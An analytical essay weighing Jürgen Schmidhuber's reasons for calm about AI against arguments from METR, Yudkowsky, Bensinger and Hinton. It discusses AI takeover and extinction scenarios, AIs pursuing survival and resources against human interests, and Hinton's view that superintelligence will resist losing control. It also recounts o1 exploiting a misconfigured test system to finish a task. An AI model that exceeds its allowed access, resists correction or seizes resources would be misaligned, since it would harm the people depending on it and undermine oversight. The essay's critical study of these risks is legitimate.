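METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reached a seemingly more reassuring conclusion in October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. If AI fully served people, one would hope to find that models could do enormous damage but reliably didn't. METR's reason for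 reassurance gets weaker as the models become more capable.

Schmidhuber could reply, as in his airbag comparison, that the break-ins are faults in tools, of the kind that societies accept when a machine does far more good than harm on average. This is a strong reply for ordinary use in 2026. The break-ins do not show that most use of AI is harmful, and METR's view of the present risk fits with his.

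The comparison works less well for rare disasters. An airbag that fails kills a few people at most, so researchers can soon tell from accident statistics whether airbags are worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saved 10,000 lives every year but had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed 100 million people. The expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, ten times the number of lives saved. Yet a decade would have about a 99 per cent chance of passing without the disaster, and the statistics would look excellent throughout. People disagree about whether AI carries a risk anything like this, and a good record in everyday use cannot settle the question.

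### Why present service says little about the long run

Even if developers, training and behaviour were all as good as Schmidhuber could wish, the 95 per cent would describe only the present mix of AI, and his argument about competition depends on which AIs grow fastest. Suppose 5 per cent of AI were outside human control. That is more than he claims, since armies control most of their weapons. At the growth rates used earlier, that 5 per cent would grow to half of all AI in about 160 years in the slow case and 13 years in the fast one.

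The commercial pressure that he finds reassuring may itself end the human-centred period. He told Jazzyear there will be "enormous commercial pressure" to build machines that copy, repair and improve themselves, because their owners will become very rich. He expects these machines to outgrow people. A company could build them for the same reason it now builds translation software, and could satisfy its customers at every stage.

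Schmidhuber does not say that AI will keep serving people as it does now. In the MLST interview he conceded that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". He supported alignment research but doubted how far anyone can control the goals of advanced AI. In July 2026 he stood by an older remark that a person who chooses to stay human "will not be a major decision maker", and said that new kinds of beings will make almost all the decisions that shape the universe. That makes the 95 per cent figure a weak argument against a pause, which is how he used it in 2023, because many supporters of a pause were worried about later systems more capable than that year's AI.

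## If control will be lost, why is he not alarmed?

Schmidhuber is calm about the long run because he expects uncontrolled AIs to have interests that lead them away from people. He also thinks people should be glad of what these AIs become. He doesn't think anyone will hold them back, and he doesn't promise that their makers will have aligned them.

### Ants and frogs

When BCG asked Schmidhuber in 2017 whether superintelligence could be dangerous, he replied that most beings are interested mainly in those similar to themselves, because beings that share goals can cooperate or compete. Politicians follow other politicians, and frogs follow other frogs. He therefore expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mainly in other superintelligent AIs. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and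 that all ants together still weigh about as much as all humans.

The claim about weight was defensible at the time but is probably wrong by a factor of about five. Earlier researchers had guessed how many insects there are and what share of them are ants, which gave estimates from 5 to 100 million tonnes of carbon. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, extrapolated from ants that people had collected and estimated that ants have 20 per cent of the biomass of humans. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, give the new total as 12.3 million tonnes of carbon, with 2.5 million ants for every person. They expect the total to rise as more data come in, partly because ants in soil and treetops are hard to count.

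Even a correct figure wouldn't help his argument much, because he chose an animal that lives easily alongside people. Ants also outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined, so humans must outweigh those animals more than five to one. Many wild mammals are more like humans than ants are, since they are large, breed slowly and need a lot of land, and they have lost much of that land to farms. Frogs are doing badly too. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists about two in five amphibian species as threatened. Even ants are generally scarcer in plantations than in forests, as Fayle and Klimes note, though planters presumably don't intend to harm them.

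The physicist Stephen Hawking, in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, used ants to argue for the opposite conclusion. If there is an anthill in the area to be flooded for a hydroelectric project, the ants will drown even if the person in charge is indifferent to them and doesn't hate them.

Schmidhuber has partly conceded that superintelligent AIs could drive humans extinct by accident, which is the risk Hawking described. He told The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, but that at least there would be no "silly conflict" between humans and AIs like those in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films.

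In the same interview he said that you should be afraid of somebody when you share goals and have to fight over them. By that rule, AIs would be dangerous if they wanted the same things as people. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AIs very likely will, because of instrumental goals such as survival and resources. Air, water, food and sunlight all have other uses, so an AI could take them from people without any interest in people.

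They add that people could threaten a superintelligence in a way ants can't threaten humanity, by building a second one with different goals. This possibility gives the first a reason to attend to people, even if it finds them dull.

### The resources in space

Schmidhuber's reply to the worry about resources is that AIs will find far more of them elsewhere. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than Earth. He is right about the number. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with its own radius R, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the distance from the Sun to Earth:

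Earth's share = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ (6,370 km / 300,000,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Schmidhuber concludes that AIs will have little reason to stay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, starts from the same number and concludes that it offers no protection. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* answers "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, but their argument is the same as Schmidhuber's. If AIs surrounded the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all its light, they would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light by leaving a hole for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give that to any stranger who asked, but he doesn't. Likewise, AIs that could easily spare Earth's sunlight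 would do so only if they wanted to.

The economic argument for trade does not show that AIs would let people buy the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive one needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they swap, they need only 25 and 45. But this assumes that both countries go on existing, and it does not show that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but people had many of them slaughtered because the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

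More fundamentally, Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system hardly matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive using only Earth's resources, while one that didn't care would have no reason to leave them any resources, however much it owned.

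This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that abundance alone will save humanity. But the tiny share of sunlight that Earth needs also supports Schmidhuber's view, because an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare it. Sparing it would also put the AI at little disadvantage against competitors. If it slowed the AI's yearly growth by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, then by the formula used earlier for competing AIs, rivals that spared nothing would need about ten billion years to get from 1 per cent of all resources to half. However, the AIs would have to care at least a little, and every AI able to block the light would have to choose not to.

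An AI might also be content with much less than the whole Sun. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building such an AI, because a less easygoing one would solve harder problems and earn them more money. As evidence he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model then scanned the network, found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This shows that training for difficult tasks can produce persistence and odd methods. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, since o1 was only trying to finish the task it had been given.

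The order of events is a more serious problem for Schmidhuber. A civilisation that already surrounds the Sun would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, but AIs will begin on Earth. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with a young superintelligence at this earlier stage. Nearly all the mines, chip factories and launch sites it could use are then on Earth, and people are using them. Bensinger and colleagues think self-copying machines could multiply so fast that their waste and heat would make the planet uninhabitable within a few months.

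Such a timetable assumes that AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One critic commenting on Bensinger and colleagues argued that takeover would be about a third as likely if the world had three years with near-human AIs first. An AI in no hurry could also send a small factory to the Moon or an asteroid and let it copy itself there, which would do Earth little harm. Schmidhuber expects self-replicating factories in space, but he hasn't explained why AIs would wait until they had left Earth to expand.

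### What curiosity protects

Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated by people at first, before they become absorbed in each other. He calls the mechanism artificial curiosity, and it is one of his best-known ideas. The 1990 version rewarded an agent for whatever its own model predicted badly. Its weakness was that the agent could stare at random static forever, because static is always unpredictable. He later changed the reward to learning progress, so the agent earns reward only when its predictions improve.

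He explained this to Lex Fridman Podcast listeners with a video of falling apples. At first a computer has to store every pixel. Once it has learned how falling things accelerate, it can predict most of the third frame from the first two and needs to store only its errors, so the file shrinks. The reward is the amount saved:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

As an invented example, a video that took 1,000,000 bits to store before learning and 400,000 after would earn a reward of 600,000. Static would earn nothing, because it can't be compressed. An agent that seeks this reward will look for experiments whose results it doesn't yet understand but can learn to, much as scientists do.

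Life and civilisation are full of such patterns. Schmidhuber says AI scientists will therefore want to know where they came from, and according to the programme for *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, this will motivate them to protect life. The argument has some force, because an agent that wants to keep learning has a reason not to destroy a source of data it hasn't exhausted, and people keep producing new data, such as music, jokes and wars.

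But the formula also predicts boredom. Once the agent has learned how the apples fall, watching them again saves no more bits and brings no reward. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs will be fascinated by life at first, but "once they understand it, they lose interest", and other AIs will then be their most interesting source of information. He describes this "lack of interest on the other side" as protection too.

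So he expects the AIs' interest in life to protect people at first, and their indifference to protect people afterwards. That could work if the AIs move into space before they lose interest. If they come to understand life while they still depend on Earth's mines and power stations, people will lose the first protection before they gain the second. He has given no reason to think that the AIs will leave in time, and since he expects them to become far better scientists than people, one might guess that they will understand life rather soon.

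Curiosity is also different from kindness. Biologists fascinated by frogs have dissected many of them. An AI that wanted to understand humanity could learn most of what it needed from archives, genomes and a few thousand people in a laboratory, and nobody would volunteer for some of the most informative experiments. Schmidhuber gave an example himself when he explained to The Hindu how AIs might learn morals. He said that parents let children be curious and explore the world, and punish them when they use a lens to burn ants. These children are already curious, but they still have to learn from someone else not to hurt the ants. It is unclear who would teach AIs once they are beyond human control.

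### A step in the history of the universe

Schmidhuber's other reason for calm concerns whether the outcome is good more than whether people will be safe. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, from April 2017, he describes building his own replacement as the natural next step for mankind. People will no longer be at the summit of creation, a position he thinks may not be desirable anyway. He says they should be "delighted" to be part of a process that takes the universe to a higher level of complexity. "And that's why I'm not worried at all," he concludes, and he believes nobody else has reason to worry either.

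Schmidhuber compares what is happening now with the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago, when chemistry became biology. On Fridman's podcast, he imagined the inhabitants of a universe a thousand times older than today's noticing that it became intelligent almost immediately after the Big Bang. All of human history is negligibly short on that timescale.

In these remarks, Schmidhuber predicts that AI will spread through the galaxy and grow more complex than anything before it, and he judges that this would be wonderful. Someone can accept either claim without the other. A person may expect a foreign empire to conquer her country and fill it with splendid buildings, and still want the empire to stay away. Greater complexity wouldn't necessarily make the future good, because a very complex universe could contain nobody who enjoys it, or a great deal of suffering.

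The comparison with the origin of life leaves out what makes people anxious. Nobody existed to lose anything when chemistry became biology. People today have children, languages and plans, and many want humanity to go on deciding its own future, a concern that the promise of a more interesting cosmos does not address.

Schmidhuber addresses people who mainly fear for their self-respect. He told the BBVA audience that humans "are going to keep doing the human thing", inventing luxury jobs that aren't really necessary but are fun and involve other humans. He reckons less than 10 per cent of the population already does all the work that survival requires, and the rest seem to find their jobs important. This is persuasive up to a point, since chess players still enjoy chess although a cheap laptop can beat all of them. But it assumes that the AIs leave people alive and with enough to live on,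 which his other arguments were supposed to establish.

His enthusiasm about AI's cosmic future is also in some tension with his relaxed attitude to risk. He told Fridman that humanity may well be the first civilisation in its part of the universe to produce AI, so a nuclear war could affect the development of the entire universe. "So let's not mess it up," he said. If so much depends on what people do now, the kind of AI they send out would seem to matter just as much.

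### Hinton's more anxious view

Geoffrey Hinton also expects human control to fail, but he is much more alarmed. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his view that a superintelligence will want to survive and gain more control, so people can no longer count on being in charge. He estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity after that point. Bensinger and colleagues quote him putting the risk at more than 50 per cent in April 2024.

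Hinton wants to give AIs a "maternal instinct" towards people, because the only case he knows of a less intelligent being getting its way with a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. Schmidhuber has instead compared AIs to children whom people bring up. In both comparisons, the stronger party has to care about the weaker one. Hinton thinks developers must deliberately build in that care, while Schmidhuber mostly expects AIs to leave people alone without it. Nobody has yet shown how to give an AI a maternal instinct, and human mothers got theirs from millions of years of evolution in which neglected babies tended to die.

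In September 2026 Hinton gave an example of how an AI without such care might go wrong, which Ma (2026) recounts in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. The AI's task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. Intelligence therefore helps with misunderstandings, but Hinton does not think it is enough, because the AI may still work out subgoals of its own, such as making sure it survives to finish the job. At present, he said, the main concern of AIs is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and people's well-being comes second.

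Schmidhuber's reasons for calm would be weakest if AIs with such priorities took control soon. They would still depend on Earth for almost everything, so space would not yet attract them much. They would also be products of today's training methods, and it is far from clear that these methods reward anything like scientific curiosity about human life.

### What he said in 2011

Schmidhuber's calm is also hard to reconcile with his argument that competition will decide which AIs dominate. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that physics and resources would determine which values survive. But in his reassurances from 2017 onwards, he assumes that he already knows some of those values: AIs will be curious, value life while they study it, and prefer each other's company.

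He can partly reconcile the two. Curiosity helps an agent solve problems it hasn't met before, and he thinks evolution gave it to humans for that reason, so competition among AIs might well favour it too. He also told Fridman that evolution weeded out individuals who were too curious, so curiosity would survive only as far as it was useful. A habit of leaving room for humans is harder to explain this way. It might survive among AIs in space, where they would lose little by it. On Earth, AIs that took what they needed would probably grow faster than AIs that held back, and by his own account the faster-growing AIs would later define what counts as good.

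The interviewer in 2011 also asked him how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. "Low for the next few months," he joked, giving no estimate for any later date. When asked how AI compared with other threats to human existence, such as advanced nanotechnology, he guessed that the risks from AI were "less predictable". That is hard to reconcile with his assurance six years later that nobody has reason to worry, since an unpredictable risk normally justifies at least some worry.
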